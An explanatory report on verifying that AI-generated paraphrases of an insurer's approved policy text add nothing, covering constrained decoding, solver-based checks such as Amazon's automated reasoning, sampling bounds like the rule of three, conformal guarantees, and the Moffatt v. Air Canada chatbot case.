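In *Grounded Decoding*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) steer generation without an NLI model. They run the same language model twice at each step, once with the question and the documents and once with the documents alone, and combine the two sets of probabilities. Tokens that are likely in both runs gain weight. They report more accurate answers, but the method gives no guarantee because it multiplies powers of the two probabilities, so any token with some chance in both runs keeps some chance in the result.

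### Do constraints make answers worse?

Blocking tokens might push a model into clumsy text or poor reasoning. Three papers from 2026 disagree less than their headlines suggest.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the rule permits the correct answer. Removing wrong tokens leaves more probability for the right one. Suppose a model has written "within" and gives "30" a 60 percent probability of coming next, "10" 25 percent and "a" 15 percent. Blocking "10" raises the probability of "30" to 0.60/0.75, or 80 percent. In tests on eleven open models, rules that excluded impossible answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percent.

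The proof assumes a single correct answer that the rule allows. But a source can have many good paraphrases, and a strict template may exclude the clearest one. If a customer asks "How long do I have?", the best reply that matches the policy may be "30 days from the day you cancel", but the approved templates might not include that form.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that structured formats often harmed performance, and that most of the harm came from the request for the format. Among 39 combinations of open model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it before any blocking began. Newer commercial models lost little or nothing on reasoning tasks when they were only asked to use a format, though one did much worse when software enforced formats other than JSON, a common data format.

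Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, attributes the differences to how close the task is to a model's limits. On hard mathematics problems, a demanding JSON format did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy but cut Claude Haiku 4.5's by 36 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found no such loss for Haiku. Much of the drop in Fan's test came from answers that ran out of space because the format required the model to fill in many fields. On competition problems, even Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent. Restating one sentence is far from a current model's limits, so an insurer should see little loss of this kind.

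### The cost in readability

None of those results concerns plain-language rewriting. The closest evidence is a test in which Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Quality scores from a judge model fell by 5 to 16 points out of 100. They fell about as much when the judge model scored the text without the markup, so the writing itself had become worse. When the models wrote freely first and converted the text afterward, the loss shrank to between 0.5 and 7 points. A company that needs replies in a special format should therefore have the model write the reply first and then convert it.

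For an insurer, the bigger drawback of a strict option is that the customer may get the difficult text the company wanted to simplify. Inserted text also can't be adapted to how the customer phrased the question, and it becomes repetitive. Rasa recommends rephrasing particularly when a chatbot would otherwise send the same reply twice in a row. Steering, the least strict option, preserves fluency because it restricts the output so little.

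A company can recover much of the readability by having the model write several plain versions of each approved sentence in advance. Staff reject the versions that add anything, and the software sends only the remaining versions. For 200 approved sentences with five versions each, staff would read 1,000 short texts, which takes about 50 hours at three minutes each. When a rule changes, they reread only its five versions. The software guarantees that customers receive only text that a person has approved, but whether that text adds anything still depends on how carefully people read it.

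## Can a logic solver prove that nothing was added?

Most checks of free text rely on a trained model's judgment, which can be wrong without any sign of it. A logic solver can instead prove that one formula follows from others, and a second program can verify the proof. But the solver works only on formulas, so the company must first translate both the approved source and the paraphrase into formulas.

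### From a sentence to a proof

The method has four steps:

1. A language model translates the approved source into logical rules and writes a list of the variables they use.
2. People who know the policy review the rules and correct them.
3. For each paraphrase, a model translates the claims into formulas that use the same variables.
4. A solver tests whether the rules entail each claim.

The first two steps happen once per source, and the last two happen for every reply. For the insurer's sentence, the variables could be:

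- *cancelled*: the customer has cancelled a trip
- *certificate*: the customer has sent a doctor's certificate
- *days*: the number of days between the cancellation and the sending of the certificate
- *mayPay*: the insurer may pay
- *willPay*: the insurer must pay

The approved sentence then becomes

R: if cancelled and certificate and days ≤ 30, then mayPay

Even this one rule forces a decision, because the approved sentence doesn't give the day from which the 30 days run.

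Suppose a paraphrase says "within 60 days". Its claim is

Q: if cancelled and certificate and days ≤ 60, then mayPay

The solver searches for values that make R true and Q false. If no such values exist, R entails Q. Here it finds a counterexample in which the trip is cancelled, the certificate is sent on day 45, and payment is not possible. R is true in that case because its condition covers only the first 30 days, but Q is false. The solver therefore rejects the paraphrase, and the counterexample shows a reviewer why.

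| Paraphrase | Claim to test | Result | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | if cancelled, certificate and days ≤ 30, then willPay | rejected | the insurer may pay but doesn't have to |
| B | if cancelled, certificate and days ≤ 10, then mayPay | accepted | none |
| C | if cancelled, then mayPay | rejected | no certificate, no possible payment |
| D | R, and if mayPay, then certificate and days ≤ 30 | rejected | possible payment without a certificate |

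B passes, as it would pass any correct entailment check. Running the test in reverse, with B as the rule and R as the claim, exposes the change. The counterexample is a certificate sent on day 20. C fails here because its formula covers every cancelled trip. If the translator took C to mean that the insurer may pay for some cancelled trips, C would follow from R and pass.

### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

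Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a version of this method. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow a company's rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The figures below come from a later version of that paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues.

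The system uses three language models to translate each reply separately. A solver then compares the translations, and by default all three must agree before the system gives a verdict. "Valid" means the claim follows from the rules, and "invalid" means it contradicts them. "Satisfiable" means it does neither, which is the result the 60-day paraphrase should get. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* suggests three responses to a satisfiable result, one of which is to send the reply with a caveat. An insurer that forbids additions can't do that, and should accept only valid replies.

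A solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In one example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. The park has a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and discounted credits that limit the discount. A chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted that answer, but the solver found that a visitor who buys credits can get in for about $35.34.

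To test the system, An and colleagues took questions and human-written answers based on 59 documents. They made faulty versions by removing conditions, reversing answers or combining contradictory ones. The final set had 377 valid items and 186 others, including a few questions that the documents don't answer. They ran each item three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody reviewed the rules beforehand.

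| Checker | Faulty items accepted (of 558 decisions) | Valid items confirmed (of 1,131 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |
| Three judge models, all must agree | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) |
| MiniCheck | 195 (34.9%) | 954 (84.4%) |

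An and colleagues' main result is 99.4 percent soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals. By this definition, a checker that rejected everything would score 100 percent. Of the system's 179 approvals, 10 (nearly 6 percent) were wrong. It also failed to confirm 85 percent of the valid items.

Suppose the insurer has 10,000 replies, 200 of which add something to the approved text. At these rates, the system would let through about 4 of the 200 but confirm only about 1,460 of the 9,800 sound replies. The insurer would have to rewrite the rest, have a person review them, or use the approved text itself.

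The table also suggests that logic alone accounts for little of the low error rate. With one translation, the system performed about as well as three judge models that had to agree. Most of the improvement came from requiring three translations to match, which also eliminated almost half of the confirmations. The faulty items were mechanical edits, which An and colleagues acknowledge may differ from the errors models make in practice.

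### What human review adds

An and colleagues also tested the review step on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later passage makes exceptions, such as for passengers the airline refused to board. The model had turned both passages into rules without exceptions, so they contradicted each other for those passengers. The solver detected the conflict, but a person had to resolve it.

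The most notable ambiguity was in a clause much like the insurer's sentence. Under that clause, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it was unclear whether this applied to those who had traveled anyway.

Reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules. As a result, the system accepted none of the 18 faulty statements, down from 2, and confirmed 45.5 percent of the valid ones, up from 25 percent. Eighteen faulty statements are too few to show that the system rarely accepts one, and the reviewers had used some of the test statements while correcting the rules. The system still failed to confirm more than half of the valid statements, even though about a third of all the test statements came word for word from the policy.

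A large policy would take much longer to review. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

### Additions outside the vocabulary

The solver can't test the statement "We settle most claims within a week" because the insurer's vocabulary has no variable for how fast it settles claims, so the statement can't be written as a formula. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a valid result covers only what the variables capture. In its example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to justify submitting homework late. The system might accept this if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

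This is a serious gap in a test for additions, since an addition is often about something the source never mentions. The system reports text it couldn't translate, so the insurer can reject any reply that contains some. But the documented ranking that combines several results into one doesn't include untranslated text, so software that reads only the overall result could miss the addition.

If the company rejected all untranslated text, it would also reject harmless greetings. In paraphrase E, "Good news" makes no claim about the policy and has no formula, so the company would have to decide separately whether to allow it.

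### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The solver's proof applies to the formulas, not to the sentences translated into them. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors and that the solver's result is reliable only if the translation is correct.

If the model had created one variable, *payment*, instead of *mayPay* and *willPay*, the approved sentence and paraphrase A would have the same formula, and the solver would correctly prove that the formula entails itself. The insurer would get a valid proof for a reply that turns a possibility into a promise. A reviewer could easily miss the problem, because "if the customer sends a certificate within 30 days, then payment" looks like a fair summary of the rule.

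Staff can review the translation of the source into logic before anyone uses it, but they can't review the translation of each new paraphrase without losing the speed that made automation attractive.

The solver's verdict doesn't reveal such errors either. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that differ in meaning from a reference formula but get the same verdict, for example after "greater than" has become "less than". A check that uses only the verdict can't distinguish these from correct translations, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. A model they trained to compare the original problem with the formula reached 0.961, but using it means relying on a trained model's judgment again.

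There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a correct translation of a claim. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works related to formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form.

### Can software check the translation?

One approach is to translate a rule's formula back into English, translate that English into a second formula, and have a solver compare the two. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried this on two Texas legal codes with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. When the formulas disagree, their system looks for the translation step that went wrong and repairs only that step. Rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, as measured by a natural language inference (NLI)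 model.

A round trip can also preserve an error. If "may pay" is formalized as *payment*, the model might translate that back as "the insurer pays", which is also formalized as *payment*, so the two formulas match. In one of Singh and colleagues' tests, a round-trip check had an AUROC of only 0.578.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a grammar and a solver, rather than a second model, to check a model's formula for a sentence. The hand-built computer grammar of English derives the sentence's possible readings, and the software turns each supported reading into a formula. The solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the software can't complete the search, it gives no verdict.

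FOL-Proof was right every time on 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a formula containing one deliberate error. The best of the judge models, all of them small, wrongly accepted half of the faulty formulas. When Clark and Katz used FOL-Proof as a filter for logic puzzles, every answer was correct, but the system answered only 25.5 to 70.2 percent of the puzzles, depending on the collection. It left a puzzle unanswered if even one sentence was unconfirmed.

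FOL-Proof covers only a limited part of English, and its logic has no arithmetic, so it couldn't prove that day 20 is within 30 days. It also accepts readings that the grammar permits but few people would choose, such as "No A is B" for "Some A is not B". "Some claims do not need a certificate" could then become "No claim needs a certificate".

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, look for a formula that may be stricter than the original rule but never looser. A model writes several candidate formulas, and a solver arranges them from strongest to weakest in an "entailment graph". Starting from the strongest, a judge model decides at each step to a weaker formula whether the extra cases it allows would still satisfy the original rule. If not, the search stops there.

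The researchers tested this on 20 AWS configuration rules for which the candidate formulas differed, and deployed real configurations to see what each rule allowed. The chosen formula was safe in all 20 cases. Choosing the most common formula gave an unsafe result in 5 cases. Asking the same judge about each whole formula, without the graph, also gave 5 unsafe results, so the smaller questions helped. The guarantee still depends on the judge never wrongly approving a step. In a larger test of 152 rules, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only cases another check had flagged.

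The same idea could help with paraphrases. Let F(S) and F(P) be the formulas for the source and the paraphrase. The proof carries over to the English texts if every link in this chain holds:

S ⊨ F(S) ⊨ F(P) ⊨ P

The solver proves the middle link, that the source's formula implies the paraphrase's formula. The first link holds if the source's formula claims no more than the source, and the last holds if the paraphrase's formula claims at least as much as the paraphrase. Neither translation has to be exact. If "30 days" could mean calendar days or working days, the safe choice is calendar days for the source and working days for the paraphrase. But then even a verbatim copy fails the check, because 30 working days are longer than 30 calendar days. It would be better for the insurer to define "days".

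### Narrower checks on numbers and records

Logic works better when the facts are already structured. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks numerical answers about American companies, which file their accounts with machine-readable labels. A language model proposes which figures and formula a question requires. Software takes the figures from the filing and accepts the formula only if the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions supports it. A solver then compares the result with the answer. For example, Apple's operating expenses for 2025 must equal research and development plus selling and administration: 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 million dollars.

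Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six models' answers to 600 questions. It rejected 1,375 wrong answers and accepted none. It also rejected about 15 percent of the correct answers on which it gave a verdict (318 of 2,182), sometimes because it had chosen the wrong year or quantity. Hall and colleagues built the questions from the calculation rules in the filings, so they suited the method. On 403 questions from another collection, VeriFin again accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it gave no verdict on 20 to 38 percent of them.

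*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a similar checker depends on structured data. With labeled filings, the checker accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions, and 99.8 percent of the answers it accepted were right. That share fell to 87.9 percent on 67 questions from another collection and to 76.7 percent on the output of AI financial agents. The checker's advantage over a judge model was smaller when the evidence was only a passage and a table.

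*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that helps write damage reports on medical devices. The system compares dates, identifiers and numbers exactly, after allowing for differences in format. It checks free text by comparing embeddings, which involves no proof. It detected over 83 percent of invented structured items and 72 percent of invented free-text content.

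An insurer could check deadlines and amounts against its policy records in this way. The software would still have to recognize what each number refers to, but it wouldn't need to translate the whole sentence.

### Would a restricted language make proof practical?

A company could write its approved sources in a restricted language, with a fixed vocabulary and a few permitted sentence patterns. The insurer's rule might read:

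"If the customer cancels a trip and sends a doctor's certificate no later than 30 calendar days after the cancellation, the insurer may pay. The insurer may also refuse to pay."

An ordinary program could translate this into formulas, because each permitted pattern would have one defined meaning. That would remove the risk of a model mistranslating the source, though staff could still write the wrong rule. An and colleagues mention Catala, a programming language for legislation that can represent a general rule together with its exceptions. It suits policies like Ryanair's, where the exceptions come in a later passage.

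Writing this way also reveals questions that the original sentence leaves open. Staff would have to decide when the 30 days begin and whether the insurer accepts other evidence. Those answers would help customers even if nobody ran a solver.

However, the paraphrase would still be in ordinary English, and a model would have to translate it into logic. The proof is complete only if the reply also uses the restricted language, but then the customer loses the plainer wording. Amazon's system already uses templates to turn its rules into "structured English" for reviewers. An insurer could send customers text produced that way, but it would just be filling in approved templates, and a solver would add little.

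A more practical arrangement is to keep the restricted version inside the company and use it to check ordinary replies. The solver could catch a wrong deadline or a missing condition. If it couldn't confirm a reply, the reply would go to a person or the customer would receive the approved text instead. This is most worthwhile for rules with many interacting conditions. For a single sentence like the insurer's, it is simpler to have staff approve a few plain versions in advance.

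Customers could lose useful exceptions as well as readable wording. AWS itself cautions that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit decisions that require human judgment. An insurer might have the rule "We may accept a late certificate if you had a good reason for the delay." A formula can record this exception, but it can't determine what counts as a good reason. If the insurer dropped the exception to make its rules easier to formalize, a customer who was in hospital on day 30 could no longer ask for more time.

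## How much testing would support a claim that additions are rare?

A solver's proof or an exact match with the approved text can show whether a particular message adds anything. Reading a sample of messages instead supports a claim about how often the system adds something. An insurer could have good evidence that fewer than one reply in 1,000 contains an addition and still not know whether a particular customer received one. For free text that no exact check covers, the insurer can at most establish a bound on the rate of additions.

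### The rule of three

Suppose the insurer picks n replies at random, staff read all of them, and nobody finds an addition. If the true rate is p, each reply is clean with probability 1 − p. If the replies are also independent, then

probability that all n are clean = (1 − p)^n

The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

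(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If n replies are all clean, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of additions, p, is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is called the rule of three. With 3,000 clean replies, the insurer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the exact version, which gives 2,995 instead of 3,000. Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that nobody observed in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

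The 95 percent describes the method. If the true rate is one in 1,000 or more, at most about 5 percent of such tests will find no additions. The 95 percent is not the probability that this particular system meets the limit, which also depends on what the insurer knew beforehand.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) replaces the 5 percent convention with a rule that weighs the harm of releasing an unsafe system against the harm of a needless delay. The last column below is calculated assuming that the first harm is 100 times the second and that the system was as likely to be unsafe as safe before the test.

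| Rate to rule out | Clean replies for 95% confidence | Clean replies under the cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |

Good systems often fail this test. If a system's true rate is one addition in 3,000 replies, a third of the insurer's limit, a sample of 3,000 still has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. The insurer could allow one addition, but would then need about 4,740 replies to support the same claim. It has to choose the plan in advance. If it adjusts the prompt and draws new samples until one contains no additions, the confidence level no longer holds, because even a system with a rate of one in 1,000 passes about one test in 20.

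Very rare failures are easy to miss. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 outputs of one model. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 outputs would contain no failures 79 percent of the time.

A low rate can still mean many additions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of messages to get the expected number of failures. If an insurer sends a million replies a year and one in 1,000 contains an addition, it should expect 1,000 replies with additions each year.

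### What counts as 3,000 clean replies?

The rule of three assumes independent draws from the replies that customers will receive. Suppose the insurer tests 30 approved sentences and has the model paraphrase each one 100 times. That makes 3,000 replies, but if the model handles some sentences reliably and gets others wrong nearly every time, the test is closer to 30 independent draws. The rule then gives a bound of about 10 percent for new sentences. Sampling from real customer conversations avoids this problem, as long as a few sentences or customers don't dominate the sample.

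The rule also holds only if the people reading the replies notice every addition. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the insurer's staff notice a share t of additions, the bound becomes 3/(n × t). If they notice 80 percent, 3,000 apparently clean replies support an upper bound of one in 800 instead of one in 1,000.

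An automatic test can miss many defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which by the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 3 percent. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A judge model also read the conversations, and in a larger set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. Nobody had connected these notes to the gate, so they didn't affect its results. Zero failures at such a gate is not evidence about defects it doesn't test for.

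### What reaches customers after a checker

Most companies would put a checker between the model and the customer. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 paraphrases contain an addition, and the checker catches 80 percent of these but wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound ones.

| | Rejected | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an addition | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

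Of the 8,860 paraphrases released, 40 (0.45 percent) contain an addition. The checker has cut the rate of additions by more than three quarters, but the rate is still more than four times the insurer's limit of one in 1,000. Only 14 percent of the rejected paraphrases contain an addition, so staff who review them will mostly see sound text and may start approving paraphrases out of habit.

A second checker with the same error rates would reduce the 40 to 8 and the rate to 0.1 percent if its errors were independent of the first one's. But checkers tend to miss the same things. In Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, 12 percent of unsupported claims got past both Jev and GPT-6 Astra. If the two models' errors had been independent, about 3 percent would have.

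The insurer sees only the 1,140 rejections, not how many of them are justified. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that, rewritten for additions, is

true rate = (share rejected − f) / (t − f)

where t is the share of additions the checker catches and f is the share of sound paraphrases it rejects. Here that gives (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), which is the correct 2 percent. But the insurer has to estimate f from labelled examples, and small errors matter a great deal. An estimate of 11 percent instead of 10 would give a rate of 0.6 percent, and an estimate of 9 percent would give 3.4. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, which makes t − f small.

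A more reliable test is to have people read a random sample of the released replies and apply the rule of three to the results. The bound then covers the model and the checker together. If 0.45 percent of released replies contained additions, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 13, so this system would almost certainly fail the test, which requires finding none.

### Conformal methods

The rule of three tests a system whose settings are already fixed. *Conformal* methods use labelled examples to choose the setting, so that the error rate stays below a chosen level. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied this to text from language models. Adapted to the insurer, their method works as follows:

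1. Collect n replies, split each into claims, and have people label every claim as supported or unsupported.
2. Have a checker score every claim.
3. For each reply, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its unsupported claims. If "We settle most claims within a week" scores 0.10 and is the only unsupported claim, the threshold must be just above 0.10.
4. Sort these n thresholds from low to high. For an error level α, use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
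5. In each new reply, remove the claims that score below this threshold and merge the rest into a text.

With 99 labelled replies and an error level of 10 percent, the insurer would use the 90th threshold. The guarantee is

probability that every remaining claim is supported ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even a bad one, as long as the new reply and the labelled ones are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source in the same way. The threshold required for the new reply is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90 percent chance that the 90th threshold is high enough.

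The position in step 4 can't exceed n, so α must be at least 1/(n + 1). An error level of 0.1 percent therefore requires at least 999 labelled replies. With exactly 999, the method uses the highest of their thresholds, so one strange reply or one wrong label can determine how much text the system removes from every future reply.

Even 999 labelled replies give a weaker assurance than the rule of three, because the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of replies the insurer might have drawn. For up to 37 percent of those sets, the resulting error rate would be above 0.1 percent. Reducing that share to at most 5 percent takes 2,995 labelled replies, the same number as before.

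Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections and labelled the claims themselves. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25 to 80 percent when the method removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 points when it removed a quarter of the claims. The results varied with the calibration examples, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

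Removing claims suits a biography better than an insurance rule. If the checker gives a low score to "You must send us a doctor's certificate", the method deletes it, and the customer receives something like paraphrase C. The guarantee still holds because everything left in the reply is supported. The guarantee also depends on a model that merges the remaining claims in the last step. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that this model neither adds nor drops anything, which is what the insurer is trying to verify.

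Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that filtering often removed every claim when the factuality target was high, leaving nothing to merge into an answer. An empty answer still counts as a success under the guarantee, so they propose also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim.

### Withholding, extracting and flagging

A system can withhold the whole answer when it is unsure, instead of deleting claims. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to limit the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. With that limit set at 25 percent and 98 percent confidence, the method answered 73 percent of questions with GPT-3.5 and 32 percent with Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model. This approach suits the insurer well, because the insurer can send the approved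 sentence whenever the system withholds a paraphrase.

However, their definition of a right answer would have to be reversed for the insurer, so that the source must entail the reply. They count an answer as right if it entails the reference answer. The insurer's sentence followed by "We settle most claims within a week" entails the insurer's sentence, so it would count as right despite the addition.

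Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, bound how much important content a summary omits. Their system scores the importance of each sentence and keeps those above a calibrated threshold, word for word. In one test, the extract had to keep at least 80 percent of the important sentences in at least 80 percent of documents. With the best scoring model, the system could remove 49 percent of the sentences in customer-service conversations, but only 14 percent in conversations between doctors and patients, where most sentences were labeled important.

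The guarantee no longer holds once a model rewrites the extract in plainer language. Kuwahara and colleagues found that rewritten extracts kept the required content less often than the extracts themselves, but much more often than summaries written directly from the document.

A system can also leave the text alone and flag doubtful sentences for a person to check. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical summaries, and bounds the chance that a summary contains an unsupported sentence that the system didn't flag. With a limit of 15 percent, the actual rate on five collections was 5.7 to 12.8 percent, and the system flagged 8 to 24 percent of sentences. The same calibration rejected 28 to 84 percent of summaries when it was used to reject whole summaries instead of flagging sentences.

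| Method | What it bounds | Level tested | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | chance that any remaining claim is false | 20% | about half the claims in biographies |
| Lee and colleagues | share of wrong answers among those given | 25% | 27% of answers (GPT-3.5), 68% (Alpaca-7B) |
| Kuwahara and colleagues | chance that an extract loses over a fifth of the important sentences | 20% | 49% of sentences in customer-service conversations |
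| Bedi and colleagues | chance that a summary has an unflagged unsupported sentence | 15% | nothing, but a person must review 8–24% of sentences |

All these levels are at least 150 times the insurer's limit of 0.1 percent. The methods can target lower levels, but they then need more labelled examples and discard or flag more text. A better scorer reduces the amount of text they discard or flag. Bedi and colleagues' system had to flag 40 to 74 percent of sentences to meet the same 15 percent limit when it used a small NLI model instead of GPT-5-mini. When it used the small model Qwen3.5-4B, it had to flag every sentence in two collections.

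*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses a method that needs fewer labels to support a low final rate. It calibrates only on unsupported examples and bounds the share of them that the checker misses. An insurer could bound that share at 5 percent with as few as 19 labelled additions. If 2 percent of paraphrases contain an addition, at most about 10 in 10,000 paraphrases would then reach a customer with an addition. Staff would have to read about 950 paraphrases to find 19 additions at that rate. Planting additions would be quicker, but the bound would then cover only planted additions, which may be easier to catch than the model's own.

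### When the bounds fail

The guarantees apply to errors as labeled, and the labels can be wrong. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label their calibration data, and in notes of medical consultations it found only about half of the unsupported sentences that clinicians marked. To test the effect of such misses, they deleted half of the "unsupported" labels at random and recalibrated. The share of summaries with an unflagged error, measured against the original labels, rose above the 15 percent limit in all five collections, to between 16.7 and 25.8 percent.

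Missing labels are a bigger problem when the labeller and the checker tend to miss the same additions. In a simulation of this, the figure for hospital discharge summaries reached 27 percent. The risk is realistic because GPT-5-mini did the scoring and may make the same mistakes as GPT-5. It gave full marks to 7 of the 19 unsupported sentences that GPT-5 had missed in the consultation notes. Human labels avoid this link, though people also disagree about what counts as an addition.

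A bound also stops applying when the system changes. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims from GPT-4 and then used it on the output of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at strict levels, and fell furthest on mathematics problems. An insurer would face the same situation if its supplier replaced the model. New approved texts have a similar effect, since a checker that works well on cancelled trips may do worse on dental treatment. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also concludes that changed conditions require recalibration, and adds that a stricter threshold can't make up for an unreliable scorer.

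Customers can change the conditions too. After an airline strike, thousands of people may ask about a situation that hardly appeared in the test sample, and some will describe their case in ways that invite the model to reassure them. Chen and colleagues simulated a rise in errors by replacing some true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and reliability fell sharply below the target. When they also added enough false claims to the calibration data, the filter met its target again but left many more answers empty. To prepare for harder cases this way, a company would have to guess roughly how common they will be.

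Even if nothing changes, an average can hide a group of customers whom the system serves badly. Suppose 1 percent of customers write about a hospital stay, and 10 percent of the replies to them contain an addition. If all other replies are clean, the overall rate is 0.1 percent. A random sample of 3,000 replies would include only about 30 from this group, and 30 clean replies can only support an upper bound of 10 percent. Conformal guarantees have the same limitation, and Bedi and colleagues say that theirs does not hold for each subgroup.

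The remedy is to sample each important group separately, which requires many more replies. A bound of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean replies per group, or 30,000 for ten groups. If the insurer wants 95 percent confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, the standard correction divides the 5 percent chance of error among them, and each group then needs about 5,300 clean replies.

Reading 3,000 replies at three minutes each takes 150 hours, three times the 50 hours estimated earlier for approving plain versions of 200 sentences in advance. The insurer also has to repeat the reading after every important change. For a small, stable set of rules, approving every wording takes less time than sampling. Sampling is more useful where the model has to answer in its own words. An insurer might accept a bound of one in 100 for general explanations, which takes 299 replies with no additions, and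 send only approved wording for deadlines, amounts and conditions.

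## What do courts and regulators expect of companies that use AI to restate approved text?

Sampling can measure how often a system adds something, but a customer's complaint concerns a single reply. Courts and regulators ask whether that reply misled the customer, not whether it matches the approved source. A harmless, true addition breaks the insurer's rule against additions but is usually lawful, while a reply that adds no assertion can still be unlawful.

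### An airline's answer about bereavement fares

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. According to the chatbot, the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and customers who needed to travel at once or who "have already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

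The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on the same website, where the airline's policy excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount six days after the death. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this a remarkable submission because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. In a third defense, the airline relied on contract terms that it never produced. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88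 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer contradicted Air Canada's policy page, so even a simple comparison of the two texts should have revealed the error. However, the case is weak evidence about language models. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so a person may have written the answer.

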